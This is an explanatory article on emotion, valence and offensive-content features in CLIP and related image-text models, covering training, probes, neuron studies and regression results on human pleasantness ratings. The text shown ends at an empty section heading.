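# Emotion and valence features in image-text embedding models

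## What is an emotion or valence feature in an image-text model?

An image-text embedding model is a neural network that turns pictures and text into vectors (lists of numbers), so that a picture and a text that belong together get similar vectors. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI announced in early 2021. Developers use these models to sort photographs into categories and to search image collections with a typed phrase.

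Psychologists use the word valence for how pleasant or unpleasant something is. A valence feature in an image-text model is a unit, or a weighted combination of units, whose activity tracks a good-bad evaluation, including emotional tone, threat and offensiveness. CLIP was not trained on ratings of pleasantness, but some of the quantities it computes from a picture rise and fall with how happy, sad, menacing or offensive people find that picture. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) describes single units in CLIP that respond to emotions.

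### How CLIP learns

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Both produce vectors with the same number of coordinates (512 in one common version), and a final step rescales every vector to length 1. The cosine similarity of two vectors is then the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders together on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. At each step they took a batch of N = 32,768 pairs and computed the cosine of every image with every text, N × N numbers in all. Training raises the N cosines of the true pairs and lowers the other N² − N. With $I_i$ for the vector of image i, $T_j$ for the vector of text j and s for a scale factor, the contrastive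 loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\,s\,I_i\cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,s\,I_i\cdot T_j}}+\log\frac{e^{\,s\,I_i\cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,s\,I_j\cdot T_i}}\right]$$

The left-hand logarithm measures how well the model picks the right text for image i from the batch, and the right-hand one measures how well it picks the right image for text i. The model learns s along with its other parameters, up to a cap of 100 that keeps training stable.

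Radford and colleagues first trained a network to predict the caption word by word, but dropped it because it learned too slowly. The contrastive task is easier because the model only has to tell the correct caption apart from the other 32,767 in the batch. Representing any property of the picture that helps with this lowers the loss.

Training on captions can lead an image-text model to represent emotional tone. A funeral and a wedding can both show people in formal clothes outside a church, and training a vision model on a fixed list of object categories, such as the 1,000 in the standard ImageNet collection, does little to reward distinguishing the two scenes. An image-text model is instead trained to match each image to its caption in a batch that can contain tens of thousands. Some of the wrong captions will name the same objects as the right one, so mood words such as "mourning", "furious"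 and "cosy" are one of the remaining ways to tell them apart. This argument is based on the loss function, not on measurement, though Radford and colleagues do list facial emotion recognition among the tasks CLIP learned. They also suspect that CLIP is strong at recognising actions because language gives wider supervision than ImageNet's nouns.

Yonekura, Kohda and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Organization of Valence and Arousal in Vision–Language Representations of Built Environments*. They predicted how pleasant Japanese adults found 1,544 photographs of rooms, streets and other built spaces. Predictions from CLIP's vectors accounted for 86.5% of the variation in ratings of pictures held back for testing, compared with 77.6% for an image classifier with the same type of encoder, trained on category labels. The gap fits the idea that captions help, but the two models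 also learned from different images, which may explain part of it. Even without captions, the classifier accounted for most of the variation. Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, likewise found that machine vision systems predict viewers' feelings very well, and they take this as a sign that much of the relevant information lies in perception itself. Captions seem to improve on affective information that a good vision model would contain anyway.

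### Sorting pictures by prompt

Once CLIP has learned to match pictures with texts, it can classify pictures with no further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one text prompt for each category, and the model assigns the picture to the category whose prompt vector is most similar to the picture's vector.

Take a photograph of a face, with a cosine of 0.26 for "an angry face" and 0.24 for "a happy face". The gap looks negligible. Multiplied by a scale of 100, the cosines become 26 and 24, and a softmax (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total) turns them into probabilities:

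$$P(\text{angry}) = \frac{e^{26}}{e^{26}+e^{24}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.88$$

That 88% measures only how well "angry" fits the picture relative to the other prompt. Cosines of 0.16 and 0.14 would give the same figure, and a photograph of a brick wall might too, because the probabilities have to add up to one whether or not either prompt fits. Adding a third prompt, "a neutral face", with a cosine of 0.25 lowers the probability of "angry" to about 67%, though the picture hasn't changed. The wording of the prompts also matters, since the text encoder has no other context. Radford and colleagues point out that "boxer" alone could mean a dog or an athlete.

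### Neurons, directions, probes and dictionaries

The exponent in the formula above is 100 times the image vector multiplied by the difference $T_{angry} - T_{happy}$. That difference is a direction, a weighted combination of coordinates on which any picture can score high or low. The two prompts in effect define an axis between angry and happy, and the classifier uses the picture's position on it.

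A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's activation vector, the list of numbers that the layer computes for a given input. It is therefore a direction with a weight of 1 on one coordinate and 0 on all others. OpenAI's account of the 2021 work describes a "Spider-Man" neuron that responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and drawings of the comic-book hero. Many concepts have no neuron of their own. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise a photograph taken in San Francisco, but they searched for a San Francisco neuron and found none. They think the information sits in a direction or in some more complicated shape. There is also less reason to expect a neuron to match a single concept in the final embedding, because rotating all image and text vectors together leaves every cosine unchanged, so the training objective favours no particular coordinate.

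How does one find a direction that tracks pleasantness? One method is a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression that researchers fit on the model's vectors while leaving the model itself frozen. Yonekura and colleagues used the regression

$$\hat v = w\cdot f + b$$

where f is CLIP's 512-number vector for a picture, $\hat v$ the predicted average rating, and w and b the 512 weights and one constant that they fitted. The weights w are the direction. They fitted them on about 80% of the pictures, tested on the rest, and repeated this over 100 random splits. The testing matters, because a regression always returns some direction, whether or not there is anything to find.

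A sparse autoencoder works without ratings. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

$$x \approx b + \sum_k a_k d_k, \qquad \text{with most } a_k = 0$$

Each $d_k$ is a dictionary entry, and each $a_k$ measures how strongly that entry is active. Researchers name an entry after looking at the pictures for which it is most active. A probe starts with a human concept and finds a direction for it, whereas a sparse autoencoder finds the direction before anyone names it. The label "anger" is therefore a person's interpretation of some examples, which may turn out to be examples of red faces.

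### Valence, arousal and the human ratings

To show that a feature tracks valence, researchers need to compare it with human judgements. The usual framework goes back to the psychologist James Russell, who placed emotions on two axes, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calming to activating).

Much of the work on CLIP uses pictures from one collection, the Open Affective Standardized Image Set (OASIS). *Introducing the Open Affective Standardized Image Set (OASIS)* (Kurdi, Lozano and Banaji, 2016) describes its 900 colour photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes. The researchers recruited 822 adults in the United States through an online job marketplace. Each person rated 225 pictures from 1 to 7 on either valence or arousal, which gave about a hundred ratings of each kind per picture. They instructed the arousal raters to ignore whether a picture was good or bad, so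 an athlete winning a gold medal and an athlete getting injured could deserve the same score. Average valence ranged from 1.11, for an emaciated person in a concentration camp, to 6.49, for a puppy in a polka-dotted coffee pot.

These averages are very stable. When Kurdi and colleagues randomly split the raters into halves, the averages of the two halves correlated at .98 for valence and .93 for arousal. Individual raters agreed much less, with an average correlation between two people of .57 for valence and only .24 for arousal. So a probe that predicts OASIS scores well predicts the average rating of a group, which in this case was American and leaned liberal. Conservatives rated guns, soldiers and police officers more positively than liberals did. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) also reports lower agreement on arousal in two other picture sets, with split-half correlations of .69 and .85,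 compared with .87 to .99 for valence and discrete emotions. If a model predicts arousal less well than valence, people's lower agreement on arousal may be part of the reason.

The standard resource for words is the NRC-VAD lexicon, which scores English words for valence, arousal and dominance (powerful or weak). Mohammad (2018), *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance*, introduced it with about 20,000 words. Annotators picked the highest and lowest word from a small set (best-worst scaling), which tends to give more consistent results than asking for a number. Mohammad (2025), *NRC VAD Lexicon v2*, extended the list to about 55,000 words and phrases, this time with a seven-point scale. Scores run from 0 to 1 in the original and from −1 to 1 in the extension, so a valence of 0.3 is unpleasant in the first but mildly pleasant in the second. Anyone combining results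 from the two should check the units.

The lexicon's valence is broader than pleasantness. Mohammad told the annotators of the new terms to count greatness, superiority and health as positive, and insignificance, inferiority and sickness as negative. He also asked them to choose the answer that most English speakers would agree with, so the scores reflect what annotators think people commonly associate with a word, rather than their own reaction to it. Both points matter when researchers use the words to measure attitudes to social groups. For example, *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) compares the vectors of faces with those of neutral sentences such as "This is the word happy", each containing one of the 25 most positive or 25 most negative words. A face whose vector is close to those of the negative words may be close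 to "sick" or "inferior" but not to "sad".

### Four meanings of emotion in an image

If a photograph shows a runner crying on a podium with a medal around her neck, the question "What emotion is in this picture?" has at least four answers.

Consider a photo of a runner crying after a race, with her medal visible. A dataset of facial expressions would probably label her expression as sadness. Viewers may well report a pleasant feeling, because they can see the medal. The runner herself could have felt joy, exhaustion or grief for someone who did not live to see the race, and one would have to ask her to find out. Whether viewers would call the person threatening or the picture offensive is a separate, social judgement. They presumably would not in this case, but their answer would be different if the person crying were a man holding a rifle.

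OASIS measures something close to the viewer's feeling. In a preliminary study of 184 people, Kurdi and colleagues tested two wordings, one asking raters to judge the picture and the other asking them to report their own state. The ratings did not differ significantly, so they kept the wording about the picture. This is weaker evidence that the two questions are equivalent than it seems, because even the instructions about the picture began by telling raters that the study was about how pictures make people feel, and defined positive images as those of things that make us happy. Raters may have been answering nearly the same question under both wordings.

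A picture can be very unpleasant without being threatening, such as a photograph of a starving child. Kurdi and colleagues cite evidence that people respond differently, in behaviour and in the brain, to pictures that seem immediately dangerous and to pictures that are merely negative. Moral judgement also needs its own ratings. Crone, Bode and colleagues collected these for the Socio-Moral Image Database, in which 2,716 people judged 2,941 photographs on moral as well as affective content. A probe fitted to OASIS valence therefore cannot replace a detector of threat or offence, however well it predicts valence.

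### Readable, causally effective, relied on

A feature is readable if someone can recover the human judgement from the model's activations, as in the regression on photographs of rooms and streets. Testing on new pictures guards against fitting noise, but the probe can still rely on things that merely correlate with the judgement. If pleasant rooms tend to have daylight and plants, a direction for daylight and plants will predict the pleasantness ratings well. A good probe also doesn't show that anything else in the model uses the direction, because the researchers supplied the ratings and fitted the weights themselves.

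A feature is causally effective if changing it inside the model changes the output. Adding, amplifying or suppressing a feature to change the output is called steering. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports that modulating certain neurons can remove concepts from the captions a model writes. Changing the picture gives weaker evidence. OpenAI describes a CLIP neuron that is active for piggy banks and for the string "$$$", and shows that forcing it to fire can get a dog classified as a piggy bank. But writing dollar signs across a photograph also alters many other activations.

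Reliance is the most demanding of these claims. A system relies on a feature if removing the feature would change the system's output in ordinary use. A feature can be causally effective even if the system does not rely on it. Researchers often push a feature far beyond its normal range, and the effects of values that never occur with real pictures are weak evidence of how the model handles real pictures. Removing a feature may also have no visible effect because other coordinates carry the same information.

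For a zero-shot classifier one can write the condition down. Let v be a valence direction of length 1, and remove it from an image vector I by subtracting (I·v)v. The gap between the scores of two prompts A and B then shrinks by

$$100\,(I\cdot v)\,\big(v\cdot(T_A-T_B)\big)$$

If A and B are "an angry face" and "a happy face", the last factor, the overlap between v and the difference between the prompts, is probably large, and the classifier depends on valence more or less by design. If they are "a nurse" and "a criminal", the classifier's dependence on valence is determined by how far the difference between those prompts lines up with v. With made-up values of 0.2 for I·v and 0.05 for the overlap, the gap shrinks by 1, and a probability of 88% falls to 73%. If the overlap is zero, valence has no effect on the classifier's output, even if a probe can predict it accurately from the same vectors.

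Most published evidence on working systems does not involve such a removal. Ghate and colleagues correlate the negativity of a face's embedding with the negativity of the words the model retrieves for it. They acknowledge that this does not fully establish causality. Both measures come from the same embedding, so some correlation is expected. Showing that retrieval relies on the valence direction would require removing that direction, running the retrieval again, and checking whether the words change.

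## Which neurons in CLIP respond to emotion and offensive content?

The search for emotion features in CLIP began with an article that Goh and seven co-authors at OpenAI published on 4 March 2021 in Distill, an online machine-learning journal. They found units that respond to the same concept in photographs, drawings and text, and dozens of these units respond to emotions or states of mind. They compared the units to a human brain cell, reported in 2005, that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name.

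The team studied the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four CLIP models, focusing mostly on RN50x4, a mid-sized convolutional network with 2,560 neurons in that layer. The layer comes just before the final embedding, in which no single coordinate is special. In the convolutional layer, an operation called ReLU replaces negative values with zero for each neuron separately, so single neurons are more likely to match a concept there than single coordinates are in the embedding. The team found these neurons easier to interpret than random directions, but reports this as an impression and gives no measurement.

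When the article describes a neuron as responding to the word "joy", the neuron is responding to a picture of the word. The image encoder has in effect learned to read, and CLIP's text encoder is not involved.

### How the team worked out what a neuron responds to

The simplest way to find what a CLIP neuron responds to is to run a large image collection through the network and look at the images that activate the neuron most, which researchers call its dataset examples. A label based on a few examples may be wrong, as with sparse autoencoder features.

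Feature visualisation makes a new picture instead. It starts from an arbitrary image and changes the pixels, step by step, in whatever direction raises the neuron's activation. This works badly for a neuron that responds to several unlike things, such as smiling faces and the word "joy", because the result is either a jumble or a picture of only one of them. Goh's team therefore added a way to push the picture towards a chosen theme, or facet. For the face facet they collected photographs of faces and trained a linear probe on the network's lower layers to tell them from ordinary photographs. They then looked for the picture x that maximises

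$$f(g(x)) + w\cdot\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

Here g(x) stands for the lower-layer activations, f for the rest of the computation up to the neuron, w for the probe's weights and ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication. The gradient ∇f measures how strongly each lower-layer activation drives the neuron, so the second term rewards face-like activations only if they also drive the neuron. The more obvious choice, w·g(x), would reward any face, and it gave the team much poorer pictures. Besides faces, the team built facets for text, logos, architecture, indoor scenes, nature and body pose.

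A third method was to turn English dictionary words into images of text, feed them to the image encoder and note which words activated each neuron most.

All three methods show what a neuron does at its strongest activations, which are rare. To see the whole range, the team divided a neuron's activations into equal intervals, from most inhibited to most excited, and sampled the same number of images from each. A person then sorted the images into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the neuron. The team had to check millions of images to fill the outermost intervals. Nick Cammarata, who wrote the sections on emotion, labelled more than 1,500 images this way. For a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, over 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to him.

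The inputs that activate a neuron moderately can differ in kind from those that activate it most strongly. An East Africa neuron responded most strongly to flags and country names, but its moderate activations, which are far more common, were mostly about ethnicity. The top examples alone would not have revealed the link to ethnicity.

As the team points out, the blind labelling measures a neuron's precision (how often a strong activation means the concept is present) but not its recall (how many of the pictures showing the concept activate it strongly). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million pictures include 10,000 of sad people, and a neuron fires strongly for 500 pictures, 450 of which show sadness. Its precision is 90%, but its recall is only 4.5%, because it misses the other 9,550 sad pictures, which are hard to find among the hundreds of thousands with activations near zero.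 The team plotted the labelled activations for three neurons (Trump, East Africa and "mental illness"), only one of which is in the emotion family. For the happiness, surprise and toxic neurons, the published evidence consists of top examples, visualisations and words.

### The emotion neurons

To estimate what share of neurons people can interpret, the researchers drew 50 at random. They judged 76% interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%), 18% polysemantic (responding to several unrelated but recognisable things) and 6% uninterpretable. The interval accounts for the small sample but not for disagreement about what counts as interpretable, which the researchers judged themselves.

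Among the interpretable emotion neurons, the happiness neuron responds to smiles and to words like "joy". The surprise neuron responds to "OMG!" and "WTF", and to faces that are mostly hidden. Others respond to crying, sleepiness, shock or evil. Together, they respond to facial expressions and posture in people and animals, to drawings and to written words. A few respond to a whole scene, such as the "creative" neuron, which responds to art studios. A few are much narrower, such as the "silly expression" neuron, which responds most to peace signs and to the pouting "duckface" of internet selfies.

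One neuron comes close to representing positive valence in general. The researchers call it a "positivity" neuron, and it responds to pictures of the words "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", and to congratulations in several languages, including the Indonesian "Selamat". They found no case of CLIP responding to the meaning of a word in a non-Latin script, so the neuron's range is limited to languages written in the Latin alphabet. Because the examples are all polite phrases, they show that the neuron responds to friendly language, but not whether it responds to pleasant scenes such as a beach.

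The team also checked the labels in the opposite direction. For a given neuron, they searched for the text that CLIP would match to it best, changing the text bit by bit to raise the score. The search produced strings containing "smile" and "happiness" for the happy neuron and "sudden collapse crying" for the crying neuron. For the evil neuron, it produced "unleash your angry evil" and "angry angry", so that label may be too narrow. These strings support the labels, but the team says it cherry-picked them from a set of 28.

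Some neurons respond mainly to something other than emotion but also help to represent emotions. A neuron for jails helps to represent "persecuted", a neuron for question marks helps to represent "curious", and a neuron for pornography helps to represent sexual arousal.

Goh's team compares these neurons to topic features, which in language models respond to a subject and everything people tend to mention along with it. Responding to a topic is not quite the same as evaluating it. Words for happiness also appear in complaints about unhappiness, and a photograph of a placard with "joy" on it would presumably activate the happiness neuron whatever the placard was about. The team also warns that the neurons respond to cues, not to anyone's state of mind.

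### The "mental illness" neuron

The emotion neuron that the team studied most closely responds to words for negative states of mind ("depression", "anxiety", "lonely", "stressed"), words related to treatment ("therapy", "psychology", "disorder") and insults ("insane", "psycho"), so it does not represent a single emotion. It responds more weakly to pictures of drugs and to sad or stressed faces. The team named it for mental illness because the images that activated it most strongly were all related to mental illness. Ordinary sadness activates it at low to moderate levels.

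That makes it risky to assume the neuron's label applies whenever the neuron activates, and a "mental illness detector" built on it would mostly detect unhappiness. A moderate activation could come from a sad face, a bottle of pills or the name of a negative emotion, and the value alone doesn't show which.

The neuron's strongest negative activations came from images of exercise, sports and music events, and many photographs of pets and travel also activated it negatively. Across its full range, the neuron looks a lot like a valence axis. But the images at the negative end are also active and sociable, so the neuron could be responding to isolation or lack of energy as much as to unpleasantness. The researchers grouped the images into categories by hand and did not collect pleasantness ratings that could separate these possibilities.

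The second reason is that ReLU turns every negative activation into zero. Later parts of the network therefore receive the same zero from this neuron for pictures of a puppy, a football match or a mildly pleasant street. The team measured activations before ReLU, so the measurements show a happy end of the axis that CLIP cannot use through this neuron. If CLIP distinguishes delightful images from merely harmless ones, it must do so with other neurons.

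### The "toxic" neuron and other offensive content

The article gives much less detail on the "toxic" neuron, which responds to both hate speech and sexual content. The two have little in common visually or emotionally, but websites ban or flag both, so captions and warnings may have taught CLIP to treat them as one category. This is a guess, but it would fit the comparison with topics. Because the neuron responds to both, a high activation doesn't show whether a picture is hateful or sexually explicit.

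Goh's team sees such neurons as a warning sign, because later computation could use them to produce biased behaviour and because a neuron's associations may reflect prejudices in the training data. For instance, the team found a neuron that links terrorism with Islam. In the team's view, however, an explicit representation is not a prejudice in itself and could even help. The toxic neuron might allow CLIP to match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it.

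Both views are reasonable, and the published evidence doesn't show which is correct. The contrastive loss rewards CLIP for matching a racist poster with its caption, whether the caption condemns or endorses the poster. The toxic neuron could help in both cases, and the article describes no experiment that removes it to see which matches change.

A later study suggests that offensive content is not confined to one neuron. In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) worked with whole embeddings. They started from random noise and changed the pixels until the picture's vector was as close as possible to a prompt's vector. They mostly used ViT-B/16, a CLIP model whose image encoder is a vision transformer, which splits the picture into patches and combines information across them. In three attempts from different noise, the prompt "A beautiful landscape"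 produced pictures that an automatic safety checker flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe. For the name of one film actress, the checker flagged 94 of 100 pictures.

The 20 words closest to the landscape prompt were harmless ("scenic", "nature", "peaceful"), but the 20 closest to the resulting picture were mostly slurs and insults. The word list had unusually many obscenities, about 1,900 of 11,913 words counting body parts, but chance alone would put only about three among the closest 20. A better reason for doubt is that the pictures were optimised from noise, so they may lie in a part of the space that no photograph reaches, where the nearest words may mean little. Kazemi and colleagues say that problems seen when CLIP is used to generate pictures need not appear in its ordinary use. The training data also seemed to matter. When they repeated the test with celebrity names on a model trained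 on the public LAION-2B collection, the checker flagged far fewer pictures, but the number rose again with LAION-400M.

### How emotions combine

English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons, and yet CLIP can match pictures to "jealous" or "intimate". Goh's team asked which image neurons it uses for such words. If one ignores where things are in the picture, the score that CLIP gives to an image and a text is roughly

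$$\text{score} = \frac{x_{img}^{T}\,W\,x_{text}}{\lVert x_{img}\rVert\,\lVert x_{text}\rVert}$$

where $x_{img}$ lists the activations of the neurons in the last layer, $x_{text}$ is the text embedding and W is a fixed matrix. For a given sentence, $W x_{text}$ is a list with one weight per image neuron. A large positive weight means that activity in that neuron raises the score of the sentence. The researchers call this list the attribution of the sentence.

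"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" took emotion words from a "feeling wheel" that the psychotherapist Gloria Willcox published in 1982. It put each word into three templates, such as "i am feeling jealous", to get three attribution vectors per word. It then used sparse logistic regression to tell the words' vectors apart with as few neurons as possible. Neurons that respond to pairs of letters were then removed by hand.

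| Emotion word | Neurons that raise its score | Neurons that lower it |
|---|---|---|
| jealous | success, grumpy | |
| bored | relaxed, grumpy | |
| intimate | soft smile, heart | sick |
| interested | question mark, heart | |
| inquisitive | question mark, shocked | |
| surprised | celebration, shock | |

In an invented example of such a code, "jealous" has a weight of 0.5 on success and 0.4 on grumpy, and "bored" has 0.5 on relaxed and 0.4 on grumpy. A picture of a woman scowling next to a colleague with a trophy activates success at 2, grumpy at 3 and relaxed at 0. Ignoring vector lengths, "jealous" scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2 and "bored" scores 1.2. For a picture of a teenager sulking on a sofa, with relaxed at 2, success at 0 and grumpy still at 3, the two scores swap. But the sum doesn't include who is grumpy and who has succeeded, so a photograph of a bad-tempered champion would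 score just as high on "jealous" as one of her envious rival.

The codes also include neurons for objects and time periods. The code for "powerful" includes a lightning neuron, the code for "let down" includes a neuron for destruction, and the code for "embarrassed" includes a neuron for the years 2000 to 2012. The mental illness neuron contributes to "stressed", "anxious" and "mad", and some codes include neurons for social groups.

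The regression behind these equations selects neurons that distinguish one emotion word from the others, so it would drop a neuron that matters equally to all of them, perhaps one for faces. With 2,560 neurons but only three vectors per word, many other small sets of neurons would probably separate the words too, so "jealous is success plus grumpy" may be one of several short descriptions that work. The inversions by Kazemi and colleagues hint at this. In Goh's table, "interested" is a question mark and a heart, whereas the inverted image for "an interested person" has enlarged ears, as if the person were listening closely. The models and methods differ, so the two results don't conflict, but neither is its model's definition of interest.

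The team tested the equations by feeding CLIP a blank image and artificially raising the top neuron of each equation, which increased the score of the matching emotion word. This test was useful because the formula above leaves out the attention step that pools the image, so the approximation could have failed. The result shows that the top neuron in each equation has a causal effect, but not that CLIP relies on that neuron for real photographs, where hundreds of others are active. The team didn't test the second and third terms of each equation this way, or test the equations on photographs of people who were in fact jealous or bored.

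Finally, the researchers analysed all the emotion words together using non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each attribution vector as a sum of non-negative amounts of a few shared patterns. With two patterns, they roughly recovered valence and arousal. With seven, they got close to a familiar list of basic categories: happy, surprised, sad, bad, disgusted, fearful and angry, except that a group around affection replaced "disgusted".

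This arrangement is striking for a model trained on captions, but it is unclear how much of it comes from vision. The attribution vectors start from sentences, so the arrangement may come largely from how English uses emotion words, which the text encoder has learned. The match with valence and arousal was also judged by eye, not measured by correlation with human ratings. The affection group contains "valued" and "loving" together with "lonely" and "insignificant", which all concern relationships with other people but lie at opposite ends of valence. At least in this part of the map, CLIP's emotion features are grouped more by topic than by how positive or negative they are.

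### Later searches in other encoders

Nobody seems to have published a full repeat of the emotion search on a vision transformer, now the usual choice for CLIP, or on a newer image-text encoder. Several groups have studied neurons in such models for other reasons, and their results make it doubtful that the 2021 findings apply unchanged.

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) came closest to a replication in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* They visualised neurons in vision transformers with and without CLIP training, and matched each visualisation with the ImageNet photographs that activated the neuron most. For one neuron in the tenth layer of a CLIP model, the visualisation showed what looks like skulls and tombstones, and the photographs showed bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons, which look quite different from one another. The researchers describe it as a neuron for morbidity and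 found nothing of that type in transformers trained only to classify objects. This is good evidence that learning from captions can produce a neuron for something menacing in this architecture too. They report no family of emotion neurons, but a neuron for jealousy or joy would be hard to recognise from ImageNet, which is a collection of photographs of objects.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) present the main challenge to the neuron-by-neuron approach in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*. They measured how each neuron in ViT-B/32, a 12-layer vision transformer, influences the final embedding through later attention layers. Any one neuron's influence was significant for fewer than 2% of images. It pointed in roughly the same direction each time, so they could express that direction as a sum of text descriptions. Most of the resulting lists were odd mixtures,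 such as one that combined stretch limousines, pinstriped suits and the neck folds of a bullmastiff.

This contrasts sharply with the 76% of neurons that Goh's team could interpret. Part of the gap may come from the methods, since a procedure that describes each neuron with up to 128 texts will tend to find more than one concept, while a person looking at the top pictures will tend to settle on one. But when Gandelsman and colleagues tried to fool CLIP with generated images containing objects that shared a neuron with the wrong answer, it often misclassified them, so at least some of the mixing is real. They also point out that many neurons encode the same concept. If that holds for emotion, a vision transformer may have no single happiness neuron, and switching off one candidate would change little.

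Researchers have responded by looking for directions instead of neurons. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that the raw neurons look polysemantic, while the features from a sparse autoencoder respond to one recognisable thing, such as blond hair or written text. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examined features in every layer of CLIP and two other vision transformers, and found the early and late layers easier to understand than the middle ones. Goh's team had worked near the end of its network, which probably made the neurons it studied easier to interpret.

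In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) changed the model itself, training a vision transformer with an embedding of 55,296 coordinates and a final ReLU. In their sparsest version, fewer than 1% of the coordinates are active for a typical input. Most of these features respond to both pictures and text, so they could name each one after the words that activate it most, from a vocabulary of 98,619, much as the 2021 team had done with pictures of words. The examples they discuss are dogs, cats, British culture and David Beckham. They could use the same vocabulary to look up "joy" or "disgust", but they don't report doing so.

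Qin and colleagues also saved the model at several points during training and saw features change meaning. One responded first to goatees, then to Ryan Gosling, then to David Beckham, and another changed from eye make-up to conjunctivitis. An emotion feature could be just as accidental, so finding a happiness neuron in one model is weak evidence that another model has the same neuron. They caution that what they learn from their sparse models doesn't transfer directly to ordinary CLIP.

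It is also unclear how many "multimodal" neurons are truly multimodal. Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, examined this for colour in an older, convolutional type of CLIP model. They made pictures of colour words in mismatched ink, such as "green" written in red, and sorted neurons by what activated them. Some responded to any writing, some to one colour word, some to the colour itself, and some to both a colour and its word. Neurons that respond to text were common, especially in the deepest layers, while neurons that respond to both a colour and its word were fewer. A similar test for emotion would be simple to set up by printing "joy" over a weeping face and "grief" over a smiling one. It would show whether the happiness neuron responds equally to smiles and words or mainly to words.

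The most careful recent work on emotion neurons studies a different type of model from CLIP, the multimodal chat model, in which a language model receives images and writes answers. In *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed three such models photographs of faces and recorded how often each neuron fired for anger, fear, happiness, sadness and neutral expressions. They scored each neuron by how much more often it fired for its top emotion than for the next highest, and kept the top 0.5% of neurons for each emotion. They then tested these sets on new faces and against random sets of equal size.

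Switching off an emotion's neurons in Google's Gemma-4-12B cut accuracy on that emotion to 35% on average, from an overall 60%. Accuracy on the other emotions rose slightly, and switching off random sets of neurons made almost no difference. Zhao and colleagues used a fixed selection rule, separate test images and a control, which is a much stricter standard of evidence than the 2021 article's. But each set contained one neuron in 200, far more than a single happiness neuron. All of these neurons are in the part of the model that produces the answer, and the study did not examine the image encoder.

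Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models*, likewise studied the language part of such a model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They used an image editor to make neutral versions of emotional pictures and compared the model's activations for each version. They found that the middle layers had neurons for the situation that suggests an emotion, while the deep layers had neurons for the emotion itself. The 2021 team had found a similar mixture within a single layer of CLIP's image encoder, with one neuron for art studios and another for smiles.

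## How well can human ratings of pleasantness be read from the embedding?

A linear regression on the whole CLIP embedding predicts average pleasantness ratings of ordinary photographs very well. It can use information spread over many coordinates, which a search for single neurons misses. But vision models trained without captions come fairly close to CLIP's accuracy, and CLIP does much worse on abstract paintings, so it is debatable what information the regression uses.

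### Photographs of built spaces

Yonekura and colleagues, at Toyota's central research laboratory, tested CLIP on EMOIS (Emotional Impression of Spaces), a dataset they built from 1,544 stock photographs. They left out any photographs that contained people or writing, which removed the smiles and written words that CLIP's emotion neurons respond to most clearly.

For each scale, 4,205 Japanese adults each rated 50 pictures from 1 to 7. Nobody rated both valence and arousal, and each picture received about 120 ratings on each scale. Average valence ranged from 1.58 to 6.01, which is not much narrower than in OASIS, although just over half of the pictures were rated both pleasant and calm.

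The regression has 512 weights, and a training split has only about 1,235 pictures. Ordinary least squares would fit a lot of noise under these conditions, so the team used a form of ridge regression, which chooses w and b to minimise

$$\sum_i \big(v_i - w\cdot f_i - b\big)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $v_i$ is the average rating of picture i and $f_i$ its CLIP vector. The second term penalises large weights, and the method estimates the size of the penalty λ from the training pictures. The team then scored the predictions $\hat v_i$ for the held-out pictures with

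$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (v_i-\hat v_i)^2}{\sum_i (v_i-\bar v)^2}$$

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every picture the average rating $\bar v$. Seventy of the photographs showed the same places as others in the set. The team kept all photographs of one place on the same side of each split, since otherwise the regression could score well on a room because it had already been fitted to another photograph of it.

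| Encoder | Training | Valence R² | Arousal R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | images with captions | 0.865 (0.831–0.893) | 0.807 (0.774–0.843) |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | category labels | 0.776 (0.731–0.818) | 0.745 (0.689–0.793) |
| ResNet50, a convolutional network | category labels | 0.707 (0.646–0.766) | 0.679 (0.632–0.720) |

The ranges in brackets cover the middle 95% of the 100 splits. For valence, CLIP's range doesn't overlap with either of the others.

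No model could reach an R² of 1, because another sample of raters would have given slightly different averages. When the team split the raters in half at random, the averages of the two halves correlated at .975 for valence and .937 for arousal. Because each half had only about 60 raters per picture, the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), is used to convert these figures to about 0.987 and 0.967 for the full group, which are roughly the highest R² values any model could reach. CLIP is about 12 points below this limit for valence and 16 points below it for arousal. Noise in the arousal ratings therefore explains only about a third of the gap between CLIP's valence and arousal scores, and the rest must come from the embedding or the regression.

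### Neighbours and distances

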